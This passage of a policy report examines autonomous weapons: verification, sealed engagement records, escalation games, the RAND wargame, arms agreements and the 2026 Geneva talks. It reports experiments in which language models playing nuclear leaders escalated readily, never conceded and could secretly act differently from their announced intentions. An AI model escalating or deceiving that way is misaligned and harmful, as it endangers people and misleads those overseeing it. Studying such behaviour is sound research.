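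The doctrine that replaced it in 2022 loosened the definition. It states that Britain "does not possess armed autonomous aircraft systems" and does not intend to develop them. That statement covers only aircraft, but it rules out weapons that somebody might build. In Geneva in 2026, the British delegate said that human mechanisms were only one part of control and that human judgement was the essential part.

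### Obedient machines and central command

Chinese and Russian commanders traditionally leave fewer decisions to their subordinates than NATO's doctrine of mission command recommends. This might lead them to keep autonomous weapons under tighter control, since leaders who do not trust a major to choose a target have little reason to trust a contractor's software. In Chinese units, a political commissar shares authority with the commander, and a party that supervises its officers this closely may want to supervise its drones in the same way.

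A leader who distrusts officers may prefer machines, because software cannot defect or refuse an order. Russia argues in its 2025 submission that AI weapons can reduce the harm caused by operators' errors, their mental or physical state, and their "moral, religious, ethical attitudes". Some of those attitudes lead operators to spare civilians.

Jamming is another reason to automate. A unit that needs permission from headquarters for every attack may be unable to act when its radios fail, but a drone programmed at headquarters already has its orders. China's 2022 paper describes the main purpose of autonomy as reducing dependence "on human and external resources", so that a weapon can better carry out the missions people assign to it.

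A centralised force could combine tight command with extensive automation. Headquarters could write the list of targets, draw the search area and forbid local commanders to change either, then send out drones that nobody can recall. The generals could honestly call this human control, although no one could stop an attack that had become a mistake. A rival therefore learns little about a country's drones from knowing that its army is centralised.

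### One drone, two modes

Arms inspectors can count missiles or measure the calibre of a gun, but autonomy is in the software. An army could have an operator choose a drone's target one day and let the same drone choose its own the next. As with the two kinds of Molniya, a witness to the strikes could not tell the difference.

If wreckage shows that a drone had neither a receiver nor a cable, nobody can have approved its target after launch. But finding a receiver does not prove that anyone used it. Physical evidence can therefore rarely confirm that a state has kept its promise, though it can sometimes show that the state broke it.

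Inspecting stockpiles would help only briefly. If 5 per cent of an army's drones contained a forbidden targeting mode, inspectors who could read the software on 60 drones chosen at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation (1 − 0.95^60). Finding none would be strong evidence about the stockpile on that day, but the army could load the forbidden mode that night, perhaps from a memory card.

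States also have a legitimate reason to refuse such inspections, because an enemy who learned how a detector recognises a tank could design decoys to fool it. Russia accepts only voluntary exchanges of information and opposes "arbitrary international oversight". China's delegate described states' legal obligations as internal affairs, for which there could be no uniform standard. Mako concludes that compliance depends mainly on each state's assessment of itself, and notes that other major powers also share little about these weapons.

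Russia's delegate objected to judging control by how well a state had predicted an attack's effects, and asked who would decide whether the predictions were correct (automatic transcript of the morning session on 1 September, United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). The question is fair because usually only the attacker knows what its planners expected. If nobody else can see those plans, each state will in effect judge its own predictions.

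Egypt's delegate wanted to keep a limit on how many attacks a weapon may make autonomously, calling it one of the few quantifiable and verifiable safeguards in the draft. Norway's delegate explained that the limit could require fresh authorisation after a set number of attacks. Such a limit would be quantifiable but harder to verify, because even an observer who could count a drone's attacks could not tell how many a person had approved. The limit would also do nothing about one-way drones, which attack only once.

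### Sealed records

One proposed remedy is to make every weapon keep a sealed record of each engagement, like an aircraft's flight recorder. The record might include the camera images, what the software detected, the state of the radio link, the software version and the time of any human approval. A secure chip would sign the record and calculate its hash, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the record. The army would keep the record secret but immediately send the hash to a neutral body. If investigators later questioned a strike, the army could show them the record, and they could check it against the hash.

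This would stop an army from rewriting a record after learning that it had killed civilians. It would also help the army's own engineers, who often cannot tell why a drone went wrong. The neutral body would learn nothing about tactics from the hashes except roughly how many attacks had taken place and when.

A seal protects the recorder's file only after the chip signs it. The army would make or buy the recorder, so it could feed in false images or a false approval before then. Outside experts could examine the recorder's design, but they would also have to confirm that every drone carried it. An army could keep a second stock of drones with no recorder and deny that a suspicious strike was its own.

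One-way drones cause a further problem because they usually destroy their recorders. A drone could send its record home before impact only if it had a working link, and other states would most want records from the drones without one. A recorder strong enough to survive the explosion would add weight and cost, and the enemy would probably recover it.

Even an authentic record would not prove that a person had exercised judgement. It might show that an operator approved a target 1.2 seconds after the software proposed it. A thousand such records would be good evidence of automation bias, but a state could respond by making its software wait five seconds before accepting an approval. Someone would also need the authority to demand that a record be opened, because a state that could refuse would probably do so in the most embarrassing cases.

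A common technical standard might at least settle what a record must contain. Brazil has suggested using an international engineering standard for ethical robots as a building block for confidence-building measures, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. China supports exchanges through case studies and scenario workshops. These could help states understand one another's procedures, but a state that took part could still load different software in wartime.

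### When a promise changes a rival's choice

A promise may not change a rival's choice, even if everyone believes it. Two simple games show why. In both, each side chooses to be *strict*, where a person approves every target and the weapon aborts the attack if it cannot get approval, or *loose*, where software may choose targets. The payoffs are illustrative. Higher numbers are better, and each cell lists one's own payoff before the rival's.

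In the first game, loose weapons give an advantage over a strict opponent:

| | Other side strict | Other side loose |
|---|---|---|
| **Own side strict** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Own side loose** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Being loose brings a side 4 instead of 3 if its rival is strict, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival is loose. A promise to be strict therefore doesn't change the rival's best choice, even if the rival is certain that the promise is sincere. Both sides end up with 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if they were both strict. This is the prisoner's dilemma. To escape it, they would need an agreement that penalized cheating and a way to detect it.

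In the second game, accidents cut the payoff for being loose against a strict opponent from 4 to 2:

| | Other side strict | Other side loose |
|---|---|---|
| **Own side strict** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Own side loose** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now the best choice depends on what the other side does. If the other side is strict with probability *p*, being strict brings an average payoff of 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*, while being loose always brings 2. Being strict is therefore better when *p* is more than 50 per cent. Two sides can both stay strict without enforcement if they trust each other, but will both be loose if they do not.

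In this game a promise can help only if loose states are less likely than strict ones to make it. Suppose a government thinks its rival has a 40 per cent chance of being strict, and every strict state would promise human control. If 80 per cent of loose states would make the same promise, hearing it raises the government's estimate only to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8), or about 45 per cent, and loose is still the better choice. If only 30 per cent of loose states would make it, the estimate rises to 69 per cent and strict becomes the better choice. Almost any state could promise not to build a weapon that met all five of China's criteria, so that promise should hardly change a rival's estimate. A promise backed by inspections or sealed records would be more persuasive, because a loose state that made it would risk being caught.

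The second game assumes that accidents reduce the payoff for being loose against a strict opponent, but not when both sides are loose. Suppose instead that accidents reduced a loose side's payoff by the same amount, *c*, in both cases. Being loose would then bring 4 − *c* against a strict opponent and 2 − *c* against a loose one, while being strict would bring 3 and 1. If *c* were greater than 1, being strict would be better whatever the other side did, and promises would again make no difference.

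A promise to keep strict safeguards matters only if loose safeguards are a bad choice against a strict rival but a good one against a loose rival. That is plausible in a crisis. An accident could start a war with a rival that was holding back, but if the rival is already using fast weapons that choose their own targets, a state may lose more by waiting for approvals than by risking an accident. However, a government could easily believe, wrongly, that loose safeguards are better whatever its rival does, because the advantages of faster weapons are easier to demonstrate than the harm from accidents that have not happened yet.

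### Would commanders be careful anyway?

Some people think promises are largely unnecessary because commanders do not want unreliable weapons. Israel (2016) argued in Geneva that states test weapons for military usefulness as well as for legal and humanitarian reasons, and that states able to develop autonomous weapons could presumably afford to test them. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* says that a drone that makes an error while flying 200 kilometres by itself could endanger friendly troops or civilians. In the games, this argument amounts to assuming that *c* is greater than 1, so a careful army would be strict whatever its rivals did.

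There is good evidence that armed forces want to keep control of their weapons. American defence leaders refused to field LOCAAS, a munition that searched for missile launchers, although its tests had succeeded. Russia apparently shot down its own S-70 drone after losing control of it. An army that has lost soldiers to its own weapons also has a strong reason to prevent it from happening again.

But Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". He also calls the human in the loop an illusion, because operators are under pressure to defer to the speed and authority of AI. McAuliffe fears that battlefield demands will displace human decisions about civilians and proportionate force.

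Even a careful commander might choose loosely controlled weapons under enough pressure. Suppose a brigade's piloted drones destroy 20 enemy guns a month under heavy jamming, and self-targeting drones would destroy 50. If each surviving gun kills one of the brigade's soldiers every month, destroying 30 more guns saves 30 soldiers in the following month alone. The commander might then accept self-targeting drones even if they killed two friendly soldiers a month by mistake. The brigade would not see this as reckless, and a promise made in Geneva before the war would be a weak argument against it.

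Pressure can also reduce testing. A fault that six months of trials would reveal may seem less important than an offensive expected in three weeks. Israel's argument that states have the resources to test autonomous weapons applies better to an air force buying a few hundred expensive aircraft than to a workshop that changes its drone software every few days.

Self-interest also does little to protect civilians on the other side. A commander can keep friendly troops fairly safe by activating the targeting software only after a drone has crossed the front line. The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia was 14 kilometres beyond the line, so a mistake there was unlikely to kill any Russian soldiers.

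## Opposing autonomous forces: a wargame and a proposed incidents agreement

A commander can test autonomous weapons against decoys, jammers and mock targets, but not against a rival's autonomous weapons if the rival keeps their software secret. Two armed forces could therefore each have full control of their own weapons and still not know what would happen when the two sides' weapons met.

Suppose two navies, Red and Blue, patrol a disputed strait with robot boats. Blue's software sends as many boats as it detects on Red's side. Red's software sends a quarter more than it detects on Blue's side, to be safe. In trials, each navy uses a fixed number of mock enemy boats, so its software sends the right number and stops. In the strait, each program reacts to the other, and the forces grow by a quarter every round. Four boats become about 37 after ten rounds. If officers took an hour over each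 round, they would have ten hours to telephone the other side. If software took 30 seconds, it would order out all the boats within five minutes.

Neither program is faulty, and either navy could still order its boats home, but each might fear being the only one to do so. Kempkey and colleagues argue that when different AI systems and people interact, failures become harder to predict, and people have trouble seeing what is happening, working out who caused it and intervening.

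### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss in about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent, on the day. US regulators traced the crash to a nervous market and a large automated order to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion, though others have disputed how much that order mattered. The selling program set its pace by trading volume and ignored the price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the selling program sell faster, although nobody had written any of these programs to cause a crash.

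Some analysts fear a military equivalent of a financial flash crash, which CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* calls a "flash war". Michael Horowitz, who later ran the Pentagon's 2023 revision of its autonomous weapons directive, and Paul Scharre also draw the comparison with financial markets in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). They note that even fairly simple algorithms can interact unexpectedly, and they worry that a minor accident between fast-moving forces could grow into a catastrophe before people had time to intervene.

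Markets have safeguards that opposing armed forces lack. During the 2010 flash crash, Chicago's futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, and regulators introduced pauses for individual shares. No one can pause two opposing fleets at once or order both to change their software, and no one can reverse a sinking. Trading programs also interact every day, so their owners can learn from small failures, whereas rival weapons may first interact in a crisis.

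The comparison exaggerates the danger in one respect. A trading program can make thousands of trades a second, but a boat needs time to reach its target and eventually runs out of missiles. A flash war between drone boats would probably last minutes or hours rather than seconds, which might give commanders a chance to stop it if they could still communicate with their boats and each other.

### RAND's wargame

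In the late 2010s RAND, an American research organisation, used a wargame to explore how such a crisis might develop, and published the results in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Yuna Wong, the study's lead author, describes the scenario in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China had become the dominant power in its region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four countries had AI and autonomous weapons. Wong's team wanted to know whether making decisions at machine speed would cause escalation to happen just as fast.

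Players could put their weapons on different autonomous settings, and they used those settings to signal resolve, much as a government might put troops on alert. A government that gives its weapons more freedom to fire is warning its opponent that it may not be able to hold them back. But the opponent can't see a software setting and may not believe what it is told about one. If the warning fails, the government has given up some of its chances to reconsider.

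The speed of the autonomous weapons led to escalation that the players had not intended. People died in the wargame, although Wong's team had speculated beforehand that robots might destroy only one another, without anyone much caring. The first deaths made it "a different game after that". According to Wong, the machines escalated in ways that people did not expect and could not manage.

RAND also concluded that crewed forces may deter an opponent better than uncrewed ones, presumably because attacking them puts lives at stake. Yet it found that replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment to an ally. Both could be true if allies and enemies judge a deployment differently. RAND also concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. If a warship slows down and turns away, a captain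 might recognise that its crew wants to end the confrontation, but software trained to recognise attacks might continue to classify it as an enemy warship.

A single game can show that something is possible, but not how likely it is. Even if such crises got out of hand only one time in 20, that could still happen in the only game played. The game used no real autonomous weapons, so the machines' behaviour depended on the game's rules and the people who applied them. Players may also be too eager to act. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) notes that games give people a strong bias towards action that real crises do not.

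Wong instead defends games as a way to help reveal possibilities people have missed, which seems a fair claim for this one. She quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that even intelligent people can't list the things that have not occurred to them. RAND recommended further games, along with checks on whether new weapons and the plans for using them make escalation more likely. It also suggested learning from past attacks on friendly forces and civilians, which would include Patriot's in Iraq.

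### Language models as national leaders

Researchers can run many more wargames if computers play them. In recent experiments, language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, have acted as leaders or advisers of states in a crisis. These experiments test decision-making, not a weapon's ability to detect, track or aim at targets. They are still relevant because someone must decide how to respond after two weapons clash, and that person may use AI for advice.

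Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each turn, both sides first assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. They then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

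| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. GPT-5.2 changed most under time pressure. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in all of its games with a deadline. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference.

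Payne's simulation also included accidents. It occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more violent one to represent a technical failure, an unauthorised act or a misunderstanding. Only the side responsible knew this had happened. The opponent saw the action and had to guess whether it was deliberate, as a navy would if a rival's drone fired on its ship.

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars resulted from such accidents. In one game it had chosen a final nuclear warning, and in the other a large but limited nuclear campaign. The accidents led to all-out war because the model had already escalated almost as far as it could. A stray shot is similarly more dangerous between forces on high alert than between ships on routine patrol.

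The rules of the game may matter as much as the model. League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue. Their AI players could write their own moves instead of choosing from a list. At first the players also set their own goals, and they avoided war even after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after the researchers gave Red an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and acknowledge that they can't tell which difference from Payne's set-up mattered. They also warn that repeating a game a thousand times with one model gives a precise result that may still be biased, because any bias in the model would affect every run.

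*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger experiment, asked separate questions instead of staging games. It gave eight models 151 scenarios in many variations and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, and no model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2 per cent of its answers.

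The same model often gave different advice when asked again. Jensen and colleagues put each question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Averaged across models, the nuclear share of recommendations also varied by country, from 31 per cent for North Korea to 10 per cent for the United States, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. A government that can't predict its own AI adviser's recommendation will have even more trouble predicting a rival's. The study had no human answers for comparison, so it does not show that officials would be more consistent.

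*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

An older study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024), comes closest to the subject of autonomous weapons. It compared how language models and 107 national security experts responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China, in which a new American autonomous weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed with details of the scenario.

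Developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently, and any government using AI in a crisis would also supply its own instructions and intelligence. The exact percentages are therefore poor guides to a real crisis. But the accidents in Payne's wargame raise a problem that human leaders would also face, which is how to convince a rival state that an attack was a mistake.

### The agreement of 1972

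The United States and the Soviet Union faced a version of this problem at sea. In the late 1960s, their ships bumped one another, and aircraft and ships made threatening moves against the other side. The two navies negotiated an agreement, and US Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed it in Moscow in May 1972. The Incidents at Sea Agreement did not limit the number or type of weapons. According to FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, it required each navy to:

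- take steps to avoid collisions and stay out of the other's formations;
- keep surveillance ships at a safe distance from the ships they were watching;
- use accepted international signals when manoeuvring nearby;
- refrain from simulating attacks, launching objects towards the other's ships or shining lights on their bridges;
- normally give three to five days' notice of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft.

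The navies would report incidents through their attachés, the naval officers serving in each other's capitals, and meet every year to review the agreement. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to civilian ships.

The annual meetings continued even when relations were bad. In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Americans accused Soviet ships and aircraft of repeatedly breaking the agreement around the USS *Harlan County* in the Barents Sea. Winkler (2022) writes in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that Pentagon officials considered postponing the next meeting, due in Moscow that May. A legal adviser objected that a delay might let the Soviets claim that the United States had breached the agreement, and that the meeting was the proper place to complain. The Americans went but declined the more lavish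 social events, and their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

The complaints led to changes on both sides. US Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that the Soviets had stopped certain kinds of harassment after the Americans raised them. The Americans had also changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers. Two years later, Lehman said incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. His praise is more convincing because, as a member of the Reagan administration, he had little reason to flatter the Soviet navy. Better relations in the 1970s may have caused some of the decline, but they can't easily explain why the agreement still worked in the early 1980s.

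The 1972 agreement did not prevent every incident, and Soviet warships deliberately bumped American ships in the 1980s. Other countries still found the model useful enough to copy. European Leadership Network's *Bilateral Military Agreements Between NATO Member States and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members, including the United States, that signed such agreements. SpaceWar's *US Russia meet to discuss intercepts at air and sea* reports that American and Russian officials were still holding consultations under the 1972 agreement in 2021, after the pandemic forced them to cancel the previous year's.

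### Rules for craft without crews

Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" on this model, mainly for craft in the air and at sea. They also cited prize law, older rules on which ships a captain could attack or seize in wartime and how to treat their crews. Captains then spent months out of contact with their governments, so states needed to agree in advance on how captains should behave. An autonomous boat with no radio link presents a similar problem.

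Existing rules do not cover such craft well. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* (2024) reports that some agreements require precautions, such as posting lookouts, that an uncrewed ship can't take, while others cover only crewed ships and aircraft. Thomas Shugart, a retired US submarine commander, drafted ways to fill these gaps in CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024). The table combines Shugart's ideas with those of Horowitz and Scharre, except for the time limit, which is one possible answer to a problem they raise.

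| Existing practice | Possible rule for autonomous craft | What a rival could check |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed signals between ships | Lights or broadcasts showing that a craft is autonomous or out of control | That the signal is present, but not that it is true |
| Safe distances | Set distances from crewed ships and aircraft | Most breaches, by radar |
| No interference with formations | Areas closed to armed or autonomous craft | Whether large craft enter; small ones may go unnoticed |
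| No simulated attacks | No blinding of navigation sensors or jamming of control links in peacetime | The effects, but not always who caused them |
| Advance notice of dangerous activity | Notice before sending craft into disputed areas | Whether craft it detects were announced |
| Reports through attachés | A direct line between military commands | Whether anybody answers |
| Orders by radio to return | A time limit after which a craft leaves unless it receives new orders | Whether craft leave on time |

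A craft could signal how autonomous it is through paint, lights, flags or radio. Horowitz and Scharre point out that such a signal is useful only if states have good reasons to tell the truth, and that a trusted but misunderstood signal could be worse than none. Misunderstanding is a real danger, because even Patriot's own operators misunderstood its firing mode. A signal that operators have lost control would be easier to understand. Ships that can't manoeuvre properly already have such a signal, and the Fire Scout helicopter over Washington was broadcasting a lost-communications code. But an attacker could send a false distress signal to get close.

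States could set up keep-out areas for autonomous weapons, such as airliner routes, demilitarised zones or disputed waters. Opposing weapons would then meet less often, so the measure works even if nobody understands how they would interact. But states most need these areas where they disagree about who owns the territory, and a government may fear that keeping its drones out will weaken its claim.

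If leaders agree to a ceasefire, they can't recall a craft that has no working link. Horowitz and Scharre compare this to the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought in January 1815 because news of a peace treaty had not reached them. A time limit would reduce the danger. If every craft had to go home unless it received fresh orders within six hours, a ceasefire would take effect within six hours plus the journey home. But an enemy could then send the whole force home by jamming it for six hours, so armed forces would probably accept such a rule only in peacetime.

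A hotline lets a commander explain that a drone has malfunctioned and ask what the other side's drones are doing. It might prevent retaliation an hour after an exchange of fire, though it would not stop an exchange that lasts ten seconds. Leaders are also under less pressure to look strong in a private conversation than in a public statement. To be believed, a caller would need to offer more than an apology, such as withdrawing the other drones that run the same software.

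The United States and the Soviet Union had already moved towards some of these rules in June 1989, when they signed the *Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities*, which covered harmful interference with each other's command and control networks. That precedent is more useful now because so many craft depend on a radio link.

### Less trust than a ban

A ban on autonomous weapons would require states to verify what each other's software can do, which is very difficult. Horowitz and Scharre argue that rules of behaviour avoid much of this problem because a rival can observe how a drone moves even if it cannot inspect the code. A navy can measure that a boat came within 200 metres without knowing whether a person or a program steered it.

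A state also risks less by agreeing to keep safe distances than by giving up a class of weapons, since it may lose a war if its rival keeps those weapons. If its boats keep a safe distance and the rival's do not, it loses very little and learns of the breach almost at once. Of the two games in the previous section, safe distances are closer to the one in which both sides do best by being strict together.

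Some rules might be self-enforcing. A state could announce that its autonomous craft will never fire first but will always fire back. If every state did the same, Horowitz and Scharre suggest, none of the craft would start a fight. This depends on each craft reliably recognising when someone has fired at it. Suppose Red's boat mistakes a flare for a missile and shoots back. Blue's boat is now actually under fire, so it shoots too, and both boats have followed the rule. If each boat makes such a mistake once in 100,000 encounters, and there are 50 encounters a day, an exchange like this would happen roughly every three years.

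Safer behaviour can help even if only one side adopts it. Shugart tested several options in a tabletop exercise with the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. In the scenario, set six years ahead, the United States sent a carrier group to support the Philippines in the South China Sea, and both American and Chinese forces used many uncrewed craft. Breaking Defense reports that the participants favoured adopting safety rules even if China refused to agree or broke its word. Shugart compared this to careful driving, which lowers a driver's risk even if others drive recklessly.

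A rough calculation shows the limits of one side's safeguards. Suppose each side's craft behave dangerously in one encounter out of 100, and either side's behaviour is enough to cause an accident. About 2 per cent of encounters will end in an accident. If one side reduces its rate to one in 1,000, the total falls to about 1.1 per cent, and it can't fall below 1 per cent unless the other side also improves.

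### What might go wrong

States follow such rules only while they want to avoid a fight. Before the First World War, prize law required warships to stop merchant ships and provide for their crews' safety. Submarines that surfaced to do this were easy to sink, so navies abandoned the rules and attacked without warning. States could likewise abandon rules for autonomous drones if keeping a safe distance meant giving the enemy the first shot. Shugart thinks missile warfare at sea strongly rewards whoever attacks first, and that both sides might set the rules aside in a severe crisis.

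The American experience with China is also discouraging. The two countries signed agreements on military safety at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, but dangerous encounters continued. According to Shugart, China has tended to treat military communication as a reward for good American behaviour, so it may be unavailable when both sides most need it. An agreement can even make matters worse if one side breaks it, because the other may treat the breach as a reason to retaliate.

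A partly broken agreement can still save lives. India and China had agreed to limit the use of weapons along their disputed border. When their troops clashed there in 2020, they generally avoided firearms and fought with fists and clubs. Soldiers died, but probably fewer than would have died in a gun battle. It is less clear that this would work with autonomous weapons, because the soldiers understood the purpose of the rule and held back even while breaking the peace, whereas a drone would hold back only if its designers had anticipated that situation.

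Published rules may also help an enemy. If Red knows that Blue's boats turn away at 500 metres, it can use its own boats to herd them out of a channel. Rivals may provoke a craft to learn how it responds. Designers can reduce this danger by publishing minimum standards and keeping the rest of the program secret, but a more predictable craft will still be easier to exploit.

Finally, states need to know who is responsible for an incident. Shugart notes that outsiders can't readily verify several things, including which state owns a craft and whether a private company is operating it. Many countries may buy the same model. If an unmarked drone boat hits a warship, a hotline to one capital will help only if that government knows whether the boat was its own. A state could also act through an armed group and deny responsibility.

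### Official steps so far

Some people in China's armed forces have shown interest in the idea. In February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel, called for confidence-building measures with the United States that would cover military AI, and cited the 1972 agreement as an example. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study whether an autonomous incidents agreement was feasible. The grant helped pay for a workshop with officials, military officers and AI companies. One participant thought people had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the time before.

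Governments have so far agreed mostly on broader principles. The United States launched a Political Declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy in February 2023, and sixty countries have endorsed it, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some commitment of this kind, by Jensen and colleagues' count.

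None of these commitments specifies how close a drone boat may come to another country's ship, or whom an officer should call after a collision. The Texas National Security Review article describes an autonomous incidents agreement that states could negotiate, not one they have signed. Civilian rules may arrive sooner. In early 2024 the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, planned to issue voluntary guidance on autonomous ships in 2025 and make it mandatory in 2028. Navies could adapt those rules to avoid collisions, but would still have to agree on what an armed craft should do when it detects what appears to be an attack.

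## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The CCW talks are the main attempt to turn separate national promises into shared rules. They have produced an agreed definition and a list of possible rules, but no treaty. In November 2026 the convention's 128 parties gave their experts two more years to draw up an instrument, and left open whether it would be binding.

### From first meetings to an agreed text

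The parties decided in 2013 to hold informal meetings, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and in 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts. The group's task has grown slowly. In 2021 the parties told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", but experts quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* did not regard this as a mandate to work on binding law. In 2023 the parties asked for "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty.

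The group spent 30 days in formal meetings on those elements over the next three years. On the last day, 4 September 2026, the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, stopped the clock so that delegates could keep working, and they finished early the next morning. Le Poidevin reported for Reuters that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions, and that Washington had formally approached at least six governments for support.

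### What the experts agreed about failures

The agreed definition largely follows the American one. But according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the chair said for the record that a weapon's capability matters, whatever its designers intended. On this point the definition is stricter than the American directive, under which a weapon can count as semi-autonomous because of the Pentagon's intentions. Patriot would therefore apparently count as autonomous even when its crew approves every launch.

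The chair also distinguished a group of targets from a category. A weapon does not count as autonomous merely because it attacks a particular enemy formation that the attackers have identified themselves, but it does count if they give it a category and let it pick objects within that category. The Zaporizhzhia drone would therefore count, because its operators apparently left it to find a propane tank.

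The elements that deal most directly with unintended engagements appear in an earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). It prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. It also listed measures that states "should" take, including these:

- limit the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself;
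- prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission, for example by learning during the operation;
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, "and/or" build in a way for it to destroy or disable itself;
- test it, including in realistic simulations;
- give operators understandable controls and proper training, and guard against automation bias.

Patriot's crews in 2003 could have used the last of these. Limits on time, area and the number of attacks would reduce what Scharre calls damage potential, because a failing weapon would have fewer chances to repeat its mistake. The rule on deactivation was weaker than it looked, because the words "and/or" meant that a drone with no receiver could comply if a timer disabled it after 20 minutes, even though nobody could stop it before then.

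By July 2026 the draft also required a weapon's targeting functions to be adequately predictable and reliable, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that the final version dropped all references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text. RBC-Ukraine reports that the two countries removed a requirement that a person check AI-preselected targets before a strike.

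The chair said the remaining safeguards rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and likely effects. That requirement is a poor substitute for reliability, because an army may understand that its detector mistakes one van in a hundred for a military truck and send out the drones anyway. The law of war would still limit where it could do so, but the text would not require the army to improve the detector.

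Delegates disagreed about how much practical guidance remained. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records a preparatory meeting a week later, where the American delegate called the paragraphs on control and human judgement "critical advances". Panama's delegate regretted the loss of measures explaining how to apply those ideas. France's delegate listed several missing subjects, including technical requirements for tests and limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission.

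The ICRC had also wanted two stronger rules. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The other would let such weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank stays a military object, but a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be civilian again by the time a drone finds it in the afternoon. The second rule would have put the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia off limits to a self-targeting drone, even if an army had been refuelling there.

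Another omission affects states that supply weapons to others. On 3 September, according to a United Nations transcript, the chair deleted a paragraph against making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Some delegations had objected to "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while the chair feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already have. Armenia's delegate said the text ought to address the risk of buyers diverting such weapons to others. A rule of this kind would have been relevant to Turkey's deliveries to Libya.

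### The review conference of November 2026

The parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' text. Before the meeting, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding instrument, and about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, Khaama Press reports. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups called for a protocol within a year.

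Russia objected on the first day to the participation of observers such as the European Union and civil society groups. Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus* reports that this forced delegates to spend much of the week in informal, closed meetings. One diplomat said that only a single delegation was actively opposing negotiations. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, suggested that other countries were behind Russia and said "nobody's innocent". His view has some support, because the United States proposed spending five years on optional guidelines, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026).

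The objectors gave different reasons:

- **Russia** sees no convincing case for new restrictions, and still wants each state to choose its own methods of control.
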